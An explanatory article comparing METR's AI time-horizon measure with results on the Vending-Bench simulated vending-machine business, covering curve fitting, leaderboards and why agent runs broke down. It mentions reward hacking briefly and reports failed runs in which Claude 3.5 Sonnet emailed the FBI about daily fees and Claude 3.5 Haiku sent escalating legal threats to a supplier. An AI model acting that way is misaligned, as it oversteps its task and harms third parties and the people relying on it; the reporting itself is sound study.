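# AI time horizons and results in simulated business benchmarks

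## What a time horizon measures and what it would predict for a simulated business

A time horizon measures how hard a task an AI agent can complete, expressed as the working time a human expert would need for the same task. An AI agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with software tools without a person directing each one. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has since published horizons for many new models.

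Simulated business benchmarks test the same models by leaving each one to run a small trading business, such as a vending machine or an online shop, for months of simulated time. Their designers record how long the model keeps trading and how much money it makes. The best known is Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs. Whether a model's time horizon should predict its results in these simulations depends on what goes into the horizon. The name is a poor guide to that, because it makes both measurements seem to be about keeping at something for a long time.

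### From timed tasks to a curve

METR uses a set of computer tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its figures, defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. (If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) When a task has no usable human times, METR uses a value supplied by an expert. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two Berkeley statisticians who re-analysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this applies to 29% of the tasks.

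METR then connects each model to a harness, software that gives it tools and runs it in a loop, and has it make six independent attempts at every task. (*METR Time Horizons*, a summary in which the research group Epoch AI republishes the figures, reports about eight.) Reviewers check suspicious attempts for reward hacking, where a model uses a trick to get a good score without doing the task.

The result is a table of successes and failures against human times, and for each model METR draws a logistic curve through it. The formula is

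ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂(t)

where t is the human time for a task, p is the model's predicted chance of success, and α and β are two numbers that METR fits separately for each model. A larger α means a more capable model at any given β. A larger β means that success falls away more steeply as tasks get longer. The logarithm means that each doubling of task length takes the same amount off the left-hand side, whether the doubling is from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. At p = 50% the left-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is simply 2 raised to the power α/β. At 80% the left-hand side is ln 4, about 1.39, and the curve reaches that height at a shorter task.

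*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relayed METR's first time horizons for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the whole curve. Going from 25 to 137 minutes is 2.45 doublings, over which the left-hand side drops by 1.39, so β is about 0.565 and α about 4.01. The curve then gives an 89% chance of success on a ten-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one. Success declines gradually with task length, so a model can complete some tasks longer than its horizon and will fail some that are far shorter.

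The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on any one task can be far from 50%. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore mostly reflects which tasks a model can do, and much less how erratic the model is when it repeats the same task. This distinction matters for predictions about businesses.

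The 80% figure also needs some care, because it can fall when a model improves. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of the measure, pointed out that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit its top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve may flatten and cross the 80% line at a shorter task length.

### Three suites of tasks

METR has changed its task suite twice, and the three versions are called TH1.0, TH1.1 and TH2. In the original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used TH1.0 and found that the best models at the time had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR released TH1.1 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mainly to include more long tasks and to fix tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring.

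| | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| of which METR timed on humans | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time, models since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time, models since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the task suite changed the measured horizons of the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulty. Horizons therefore depend on the suite used, and comparing a TH1.0 figure with a TH1.1 figure can introduce an error of half or more.

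By early 2026 the leading models failed few of the tasks in METR's suite, which made their time horizons hard to estimate. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for one new model was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. In May 2026 METR added a standing warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 suite, so two models measured at 17 and 30 hours may not differ at all.

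METR introduced TH2 in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives a current doubling time of 3.6 months. At that pace horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. METR also tested the models on work that requires judgement, and they performed less well. In one exercise they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

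### How firm the numbers are

The growth trend has held up better than the individual horizons. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) said its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models approached the ceiling of the task suite. It had just corrected a mistake in regularization, which limits how closely the fitted curve can follow the data. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones.

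In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested a more basic assumption in METR's formula, that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. They estimated the shape of this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. It was close to linear over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly harder for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look alike on METR's chart.

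Their revised curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight-line version on all twelve scores they computed. Most of the improvement came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest models the old and new curves nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also computed an ability score for each model without using human time, and after rescaling, it matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). So METR's horizons rank models well on these tasks even where the conversion to human minutes is off. They warn that this relation may not hold for tasks longer than the current ones.

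The human times are the other weak spot, since METR treats each as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post of 29 November, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons were much less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more capable people, but the data needed to check this are not public.

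An error that multiplies every human completion time by the same factor shifts all the horizons together and doesn't change the order of the models. A comparison with business results mostly depends on that order, so this kind of error matters little there. But the order of the top models is partly guesswork because their confidence intervals overlap heavily. Forecasts are even less reliable. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the TH1.1 data and found that they match past data equally well but give very different predictions.

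### Is a year of shopkeeping a long task?

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR says explicitly that it does not mean the agent can work unattended for two hours, though people often read it that way. An agent that succeeds at such a task typically finishes several times faster than the expert, partly because it writes in one go what a person would write in stages. An agent with a ten-minute horizon can also run for a week if someone keeps the loop going, but the horizon guarantees nothing about the state its work would be in by then.

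A business simulation also has its own calendar, which advances by a day whenever the agent finishes its day's business. A simulated year is therefore not a year of expert work or a year of running time, so it makes no sense to treat a 365-day simulation as some 4,000 times longer than a two-hour horizon.

How METR would count the job depends on its rule that a task is a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split up. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could take one each. Its standard example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new faults that only make sense to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

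The prediction depends heavily on whether running a shop is more like one long task or many short ones. Suppose the shop needs an hour of a competent person's attention each day. If the year counts as a single task, it is 365 hours long, and the GPT-5 curve worked out above gives a chance of success under 2%, though the curve shouldn't be trusted that far outside its data. If the year counts as 365 separate one-hour jobs, the same curve gives about a 66% chance of success on each, or about 240 good days, and the agent ends the year with a mediocre shop that is still in business.

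A simulated year of running a business can be seen as many short tasks or as one long task. Much of the daily work is repetitive, such as checking stock, ordering what is low, collecting takings and adjusting prices. Someone new could take over on any morning using the accounts. But the accounts have to be right, and money spent on the wrong goods in March is still gone in June. If an agent wrongly believes a delivery has arrived, it will base its next decisions on that mistake, and the days are no longer separate tasks. The designers of a simulation determine how much of the year is routine and how much depends on earlier events. This balance may differ between simulations and can only be found by examining the runs.

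### Why people expected a connection

Andon Labs argues that AI agents will soon manage whole businesses, because they can already write code on their own for hours and people keep giving them larger jobs. It says that managing a business will require agents to stay coherent for far longer. Long-term coherence, a term associated with OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, is a model's ability to keep to its purpose through a long stretch of work.

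In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the first results, METR similarly observed from its own data that agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the knowledge or skill needed for any one of them. If that is why they fail at long software tasks, then whatever lengthens their time horizons should also help them keep a simulated business running.

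But long tasks may be hard for other reasons. They may contain more places where the agent needs expertise it lacks, and an agent that gets better at programming may not get steadier at running a shop. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work. Its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, which involve dealing with other people and have no automatic test of success, and agents do worse as tasks get messier. Human time is also sometimes a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own attempt to repeat the analysis on video-understanding tasks, where human time had little to do with whether the AI succeeded, and to a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues with a similar finding across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

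Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, the horizons extrapolated for current models on METR's scale are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure these horizons. They are extrapolated using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, and Naam addresses the objection that this index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons on METR's scale. Even if the ratios are several times too large, they are a reason not to read a horizon as a forecast for messier work. However, they don't count against the weaker claim that a model with a longer horizon will do better at such work than a model with a shorter one.

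### Four predictions

That weaker claim is the one the simulations can test. If horizons carry over to running a business, then:

1. Models with longer horizons should survive longer, where survival means how far into a run the agent is still selling goods. (A run is one complete attempt by one model at one simulation.)
2. They should earn more. This asks for more than survival does, since an agent can stay in business all year by doing very little.
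3. The order of models by horizon should resemble their order by business results, including among models of similar strength.
4. Their results should vary less from run to run. An agent that seldom loses the thread should have fewer disastrous runs to set against its good ones.

The fourth has the weakest support in METR's data. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, with the probability given by the curve, all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that they do in 83%. Because repeated attempts at software tasks vary so little, time horizons have captured little about differences in consistency between models. A large spread between runs of a business simulation would then reflect something that time horizons have not measured.

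The first prediction can be tested only while some models' businesses still fail. Once they all last the full simulated year, survival can't be used to compare horizons. The second and third predictions are hard to test because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Almost any two benchmarks will therefore agree across models released from 2024 to 2026, which shows that both track general progress. A real test of the horizon is whether it can order models released within a few months of each other, but overlapping intervals make it least precise for those models.

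For the third prediction the natural measure is Spearman's rank correlation. It compares two orderings of the same items and runs from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). Say that models A, B, C and D have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and that they earn $500, $2,000, $1,500 and $9,000. By horizon the ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, and by earnings they are 1, 3, 2, 4. One squares the difference in rank for each model and adds up the squares, which gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. The formula is

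rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / ( n × (n² − 1) )

and with n = 4 models it comes to 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. If D had earned $90,000 the answer would be the same, because only the order counts. This suits horizons well, given the doubts about their exact size. But 0.8 from four models is thin evidence. Of the 24 possible orders of four models, four score 0.8 or better, so a random shuffle would do as well one time in six.

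Testing the fourth prediction requires a measure of spread that doesn't penalise a model for dealing in larger sums. The coefficient of variation does this by dividing the standard deviation of a model's results by their mean. A model that earns $800, $1,000 and $1,200 in three runs has a mean of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $200, so its coefficient is 0.2. A model that earns $0, $1,000 and $5,000 has twice the mean, $2,000, but its standard deviation is about $2,650, so its coefficient is 1.3. The second model has higher average earnings even though it earned nothing in one of its three runs. The coefficient is unreliable when the mean is close to zero or negative, as it can be for a business that loses money, and in those cases the individual runs are a better guide.

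## Vending-Bench: earnings, survival and spread between runs

Andon Labs released the first Vending-Bench in February 2025. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) deliberately made every step of the job easy, so that only its length makes it hard. METR had found that AI agents gain far less than people do from extra time on complex research tasks, and it was unclear whether the same holds for simple work. An agent that can't keep a vending machine stocked for three months is more likely to have lost track of what it is doing than to lack expert knowledge.

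### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day to operate the machine. The machine has twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones. The agent has to find its own suppliers, and buying stock takes several steps:

1. The agent uses a search engine to find out which products sell well in vending machines and which wholesalers are near its address.
2. It emails the wholesalers to ask what they offer.
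3. When the next simulated day begins, the language model GPT-4o writes a reply for each wholesaler that exists in the real world, using facts about the company from a web search.
4. The agent sends an order by email, with the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account number for the wholesaler to charge.
5. The goods reach the agent's storage a few days later, and an email announces them.

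The goods are then in storage. For physical work, the main agent has to send written instructions to a sub-agent, a second AI agent that stands in for a human worker or a robot. The sub-agent can move goods from storage to the machine, collect the cash, set prices and count the items in the slots. The main agent can ask it afterwards what it did.

Each use of a tool moves the simulated clock forward by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, depending on the tool. The agent can also skip to the next day, and every morning it receives a list of what customers bought and a notice of any new email. The model's context window, the text it can take into account at one step, holds only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, a little over 20,000 words. To make up for this limit, the agent can store unlimited notes in a scratchpad and two databases.

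A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time. The score is net worth, which is the agent's cash plus the cash still in the machine and the wholesale value of unsold stock.

### One day's sales

The simulation calculates sales once a day for every product in the machine. GPT-4o first gives each product three fixed values: a reference price, a base number of daily sales and a price elasticity, which is how much sales change with price. The simulation then adjusts the base number in several stages.

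This example and the table use made-up numbers, and the example applies the simplest form of the elasticity rule. A can of cola has a reference price of $2.00, base sales of 8 cans a day and an elasticity of −1.5, meaning that sales fall by 1.5% for every 1% that the price is above the reference. The agent charges $2.40, which is 20% above the reference, so sales fall by 30%.

| Stage | Sunny Saturday in June | Rainy Monday in February |
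|---|---|---|
| Base sales | 8 | 8 |
| Price effect (× 0.7) | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Day, month and weather | × 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.1 = 9.6 | × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.9 |
| Product variety (× 0.9) | 8.6 | 2.6 |
| Random noise (−0.4), then rounding | 8 | 2 |

The variety stage increases sales for a good mix of products and reduces them by up to half if the machine offers too many. The simulation then caps sales at the number of cans in the machine. If customers would buy eight cans on a Saturday but the agent has loaded only five, it sells five and permanently loses the other three sales.

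If the agent pays $1.00 wholesale for each can, it makes a profit of $11.20 on the Saturday and $2.80 on the Monday. At the reference price it would have sold 12 cans on the Saturday and made $12.00. Overpricing by a fifth therefore cost it 80 cents that day, while an empty slot would have cost it the whole day's profit. With numbers like these, an agent can price fairly badly and still do well if it keeps the machine full.

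The agent is shown only how many units it sold, not the multipliers, and has to work out the pattern from that. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked average daily sales for each product and found that weekends were busier.

### The first results

Backlund and Petersson tested nine models and one person. In their table, survival is the day sales stopped, as a share of the run. Both survival columns are averages over a model's runs.

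| | Mean net worth | Worst net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold | Day sales stopped | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 | 86 | 80% |
| Human | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 | 67 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 | 35 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 | 71 | 73% |
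| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 0 | 15 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 | 8 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 0 | 50 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 | 65 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 118 | 25 | 16% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Four of the nine ended, on average, with less than the $500 they started with. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and worst results are identical, which would be very unlikely across five runs, so its row probably comes from a single run.

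Selling many units did not guarantee a profit. GPT-4o mini sold more units than the human but set its prices too low. Before daily fees, it made roughly 60 cents per unit, compared with $1.39 for the human.

Net worth can also hide a failed run, because an agent that stops trading early keeps nearly all its money and can finish ahead of one that trades badly for months. The lowest net worth for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash was $476, which is the starting money minus twelve daily fees. GPT-4o sold at least 108 units in every run, yet its average net worth was well below $476. Units sold are therefore a better sign of whether a business was running at all.

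The score also counts stock that the agent may never sell. Across the ten runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more than $500 in cash, and a different run had the highest net worth. In that run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new goods when the machine ran low, although it had plenty in storage. The human ended with about as much cash as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with different starting balances and daily fees. Starting with $100 instead of $500 cut its sales sharply, because it had less time to place a first order before the fees used up its money. Starting with $2,500 raised sales only slightly, and the runs varied too much to be sure of the increase. With a $5 daily fee, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee did not increase sales. Without a regular cost, the model tended to get stuck in a loop of waiting for the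 next day.

### What the averages hide

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean score of $2,218 combines three runs in which it raised its net worth with two in which it didn't, so the mean doesn't represent a typical run. The five scores total about $11,090, and the two unprofitable runs scored between $476 and $500 each, so the three profitable runs must have averaged about $3,375. In its worst run, the model acted as though its first orders had arrived when they were still on the way, and it sold nothing.

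The coefficient of variation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's final net worth is at least 0.71, the value it would have if the three good runs had ended with exactly the same net worth. This is a very large spread for one model doing one job under identical rules. On METR's software tasks, by contrast, repeated attempts by the same model at the same task usually have the same outcome.

Gemini 1.5 Flash is a more extreme case. Four of its five runs failed within a few days without a single sale, so its above-$500 average came entirely from the fifth. That run must have sold all of its roughly 445 units and finished with between $860 and $955, which is more than the human made. The weakest models could therefore sometimes do the whole job, but not reliably.

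The spread also limits how much one can conclude from five runs. o3-mini made a profit in four runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three, though o3-mini's average net worth was less than half of Sonnet's. These counts are weak evidence of reliability, since three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The averages are not much more certain. The standard error of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean (the typical error from having only five runs) is at least $700, and its lead over o3-mini is $1,311, less than twice that. Backlund and Petersson call the lead significant, but a second set of five runs could have narrowed it a great deal. Several lower-ranked models have averages within a few dollars of each other, so their order is close to arbitrary.

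A small spread between runs can also reflect consistently poor results. GPT-4o's worst run reached 79% of its average, compared with 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only because GPT-4o lost money so consistently. Every agent also starts with $500, which raises the scores of models that sell little and makes their results look more alike than their sales were.

### One person, one afternoon

The human baseline of $844 comes from one person who played the agent's part for five hours. Backlund and Petersson built a chat interface in which this person wrote the text and chose the tools. The participant had the same instructions as the models and no prior knowledge of the task. They reached day 67 and were still selling when the session ended.

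The human baseline is a single session, so it has no spread to compare with the models'. Backlund and Petersson expect that human results would vary much less. When asked, the participant thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they repeated the task. That is plausible, because the delivery mix-ups that derailed the models are easy for a person to sort out by waiting a few hours and checking again. But it is one person's guess about their own performance. The baseline's first place for worst net worth is even weaker evidence of consistency, because each model had five chances to have a bad run and the human had one.

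The short session also lowered the human's score. The participant gained $344 in 67 days, or about $5.10 a day. o3-mini ranks above the human with $907, but its runs lasted about 107 days on average, so it gained about $3.80 a day. At the same daily rate, the participant would have passed o3-mini in about two more weeks of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead is more solid because it gained about $14 a day. It also found the weekend pattern, which the human missed. The human haggled with suppliers over prices and bought a wide range of products to see what would sell.

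"Better than the human baseline" means better than a beginner's first 67 days. An experienced operator with a full year would have set a much higher baseline. As a rough measure of the workload, five hours for 67 days is about four and a half minutes of human attention per simulated day, and most days were probably routine.

### The leaderboard through 2025

Andon Labs kept adding new models to its public leaderboard. By the summer of 2025 these included xAI's Grok 4, which averaged $4,694 over five runs, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Mordi, writing for the website Aigazine, reported that Grok 4's worst run ended with $3,333. That is about what Claude 3.5 Sonnet's good runs had averaged.

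Grok 4's results also varied less relative to their mean than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Its five runs had a mean of $4,694 and a minimum of $3,333, so their coefficient of variation was between 0.16 and 0.65. The upper bound assumes four runs at the minimum and a fifth at about $10,100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coefficient was at least 0.71.

GPT-5 came second on the leaderboard Mordi describes, and Claude Opus 4 was some way behind. The last column of this table shows each model's average gain over the starting $500, divided by the units it sold.

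| | Mean net worth | Mean units sold | Gain per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (February) | $2,218 | 1,560 | $1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | $2,077 | 1,412 | $1.12 |
| GPT-5 | $3,579 | 2,471 | $1.25 |
| Grok 4 | $4,694 | 4,569 | $0.92 |

Grok 4 came first by selling nearly twice as many units as GPT-5, although it gained less on each. Claude Opus 4 is newer and generally more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its average was $141 lower. That difference is far smaller than the standard error, so the two are best treated as level on earnings.

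Survival improved along with earnings. In its average run, Grok 4 was still selling on day 324, 99.5% of the way through. Most of the other models that Andon Labs added during 2025 also kept selling almost to the end. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sold a fair number of units even in its worst run but earned less than the leaders. Progress was uneven, and Mordi notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 trailed in both net worth and days of selling.

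Backlund and Petersson said in February 2025 that they would consider the benchmark saturated once models reached a high net worth with little variation between runs. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro were the last notable additions before Andon Labs retired the benchmark in November 2025. By then, survival no longer distinguished the leading models, because most of them scored close to 100% on it. The benchmark's successor runs for a full simulated year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

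### Why days survived can mislead

The original runs stop after a fixed number of messages, so an agent that checks its stock, writes notes and questions its sub-agent every day gets through fewer simulated days. GPT-5.1 reached only day 136, less than half as far as Grok 4, but it sold goods throughout its run, so the low day count doesn't mean that its business had collapsed.

If both models used their full 2,000 messages, GPT-5.1 used about 15 per day and Grok 4 about 6. A difference like that has a large effect on earnings. If two agents each make $13 a day after fees, the one that uses 6 messages a day trades for 333 days and finishes with about $4,800, while the one that uses 15 trades for 133 days and finishes with about $2,200. The first agent scores more than twice as high because it uses fewer messages per day, even though both are equally good at running the machine.

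Grok 4 seems to have earned more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly because its runs lasted more than twice as long and none of them failed. It gained about $13 per simulated day, roughly the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $14. (The $14 estimate assumes an average run of about 124 days, inferred from the survival figures.) Avoiding failure is evidence of coherence, but stretching the message allowance over more days may only reflect a terser style.

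Measuring survival as a share of the run removes part of the problem, since GPT-5.1 then gets credit for selling to the end. But a short run is still easier to survive. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance each day of a breakdown, after which it stops running the business sensibly and rarely recovers. It would avoid a breakdown for 67 days 71% of the time, for 136 days 51% of the time, and for 324 days only 20% of the time. A perfect record over the human's 67 days or GPT-5.1's 136 is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than Grok 4's near-perfect record over 324.

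The share also overstates how long agents that break down keep working, because simulated time advances only when an agent uses its tools. In its worst run, o3-mini failed to make a working tool call for about 1,300 of its 2,000 messages. Hardly any simulated time passed in that stretch, so a measure in days leaves most of it out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run similarly used 1,076 messages to cover about 18 days. The survival figures for the early models are therefore probably too high, and the improvement during 2025 was, if anything, larger than the percentages suggest.

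### The same model through a different provider

Kimi K2 Thinking's entry on the leaderboard changed without any change to the model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind it, publishes the model's weights, so other companies can run it on their own servers and sell access. Andon Labs first tested it through one of these companies. AIToolly's *Kimi K2 Thinking Achieves Top Performance on Vending-Bench* (2025) reports that Andon Labs then repeated the test through Moonshot's own service, after a suggestion that the model would handle tools better there.

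Kimi K2 Thinking's average net worth rose markedly when it was run through Moonshot instead of an outside provider. Diakov, at Aigazine, describes a chart with both results. Through the outside provider, the model stayed close to other open models such as Qwen3 and gpt-oss-120b. Through Moonshot, it climbed above all of them and above the human baseline before levelling off, though Grok 4 remained well ahead. Chance may explain part of the rise, because the same model's results can vary greatly from run to run.

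Errors in tool calls are a plausible mechanism, because the agent does everything by calling tools and a call works only if the model writes it in exactly the right format. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot AI acknowledges that the performance of its Kimi K2 models differs between providers and cites the Andon Labs rerun as independent confirmation. Moonshot has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells the service that performed better, but it has also published measurements. In its *K2 Vendor Verifier* (2025), the share of tool calls in the correct format ranged from 83% to 96% across five outside providers. Moonshot also scored how closely each provider's version matched the official one in deciding when to call a tool. Its own service averaged 76% in repeated tests, and it treats anything above 73% as acceptable. Two providers fell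 below that, at 72% and 68%.

Small error rates add up in a simulation with a message limit. If the agent sends half of the 2,000 messages in a run and each of its messages contains one tool call, about 40 calls fail with a provider that is 96% accurate and about 170 fail with one that is 83% accurate. Each failed call also uses up the message that answers it, so the 130 extra failures take about 260 messages. At the six messages a day that Grok 4 used, the agent would lose about six weeks of trading, even if it recovered from every failure.

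## Why Vending-Bench runs broke down, and whether a full context window was to blame

Most of the failed runs in the first Vending-Bench began with a small mistake about a delivery. An agent that places an order receives a confirmation email with an expected arrival date. The agent's day starts in the morning, but the goods may not reach storage until later that day. Backlund and Petersson read the transcripts and found that the models usually failed in the same way:

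1. On the morning of the expected date, the agent assumes that the goods have arrived.
2. It tells its sub-agent to restock the machine.
3. The sub-agent reports an error, because the goods aren't in storage yet.
4. The agent settles on a wrong explanation for the error and starts working on that instead.
5. The goods arrive, but they stay in storage because the agent doesn't look again.

The model mistook a promised date for a delivery partly because of the simulation's timetable, and the mistake would matter much less if goods arrived overnight. Its failure to check again is a more general weakness, which turned a delay of a few hours into the end of the business.

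### Four runs that went wrong

In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model couldn't stock the machine and misread the rules as ending a run after ten days without sales, rather than ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for a way to reach company executives, who don't exist in the simulation, and then announced that it was closing the business. The $2 daily fee continued, and the model treated it as theft and emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime. When an automatic message prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that the matter now belonged to law enforcement. It had paid $24 in fees and still had $476, enough to cover another 238 days.

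Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before an order arrived, and wrongly concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day threatening legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. At one point it demanded $30,926.50: a $272.50 refund, $154 for 77 days of fees and $30,500 for the destruction of its business.

o3-mini's worst run also started with an order that was still on its way. The model first tried to find someone who could resolve the problem. Later it stopped calling tools in the required format and typed out its intentions instead, announcing again and again that it would now move to the next day. Each time it named the right tool without actually calling it, and it did this for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. By then the delivery no longer mattered, because the model couldn't act on anything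 it decided.

Gemini 2.0 Flash is the exception, because it recovered. By message 245 it had declared the business a failure, and some 700 messages later it was begging for something to do. It then began to narrate its situation as a story about a despairing agent. In the story the agent checked its inbox, and the model noticed that the delivery email, which had been there for much of that time, was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It sent the sub-agent to try restocking again and made some sales.

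Other runs went wrong in similar ways. Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as though it had run out of money when it still had about half its starting balance. In another run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had poor sales because it hadn't worked out how to stock the machine, but it blamed the location and began looking into permits for a new one.

### The case against the context window

Backlund and Petersson tested whether the runs broke down because the agents had too much text to process, and argued against this explanation on several grounds. It was a possible cause because language models often get worse as their input grows, and these agents built up long histories.

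In most of the experiments, the harness gave each model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, far below the 100,000 to 2 million tokens the models could accept. Backlund and Petersson reasoned that if growing input caused the breakdowns, models should break down while the window was still filling, because the input stays the same length after that. They compared the average day on which each model stopped selling with the average day on which its 30,000-token memory became full.

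| | Day memory was full | Day sales stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns of days is 0.167, which indicates little relationship. Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, and its performance declined over time even with 10,000.

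The Vending-Bench paper's summary says the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits, but its detailed analysis claims only that growing input can't be the sole cause. The paper also says that models generally stop making sales long after their memory is full, but only four of the nine models did. Three others stopped within a week of that point, and two stopped before it.

### One model decides the correlation

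The nine published pairs do give a correlation of 0.167, but without Gemini 2.0 Pro the other eight give 0.81, a strong correlation. (The 0.81 is a new calculation from Backlund and Petersson's published table.) Gemini 2.0 Pro's figures probably come from a single run, which is a reason to give them less weight. Spearman's rank correlation, which depends less on extreme values, is 0.57 with all nine models and 0.88 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. The low published figure is therefore weak evidence that the two events are unrelated.

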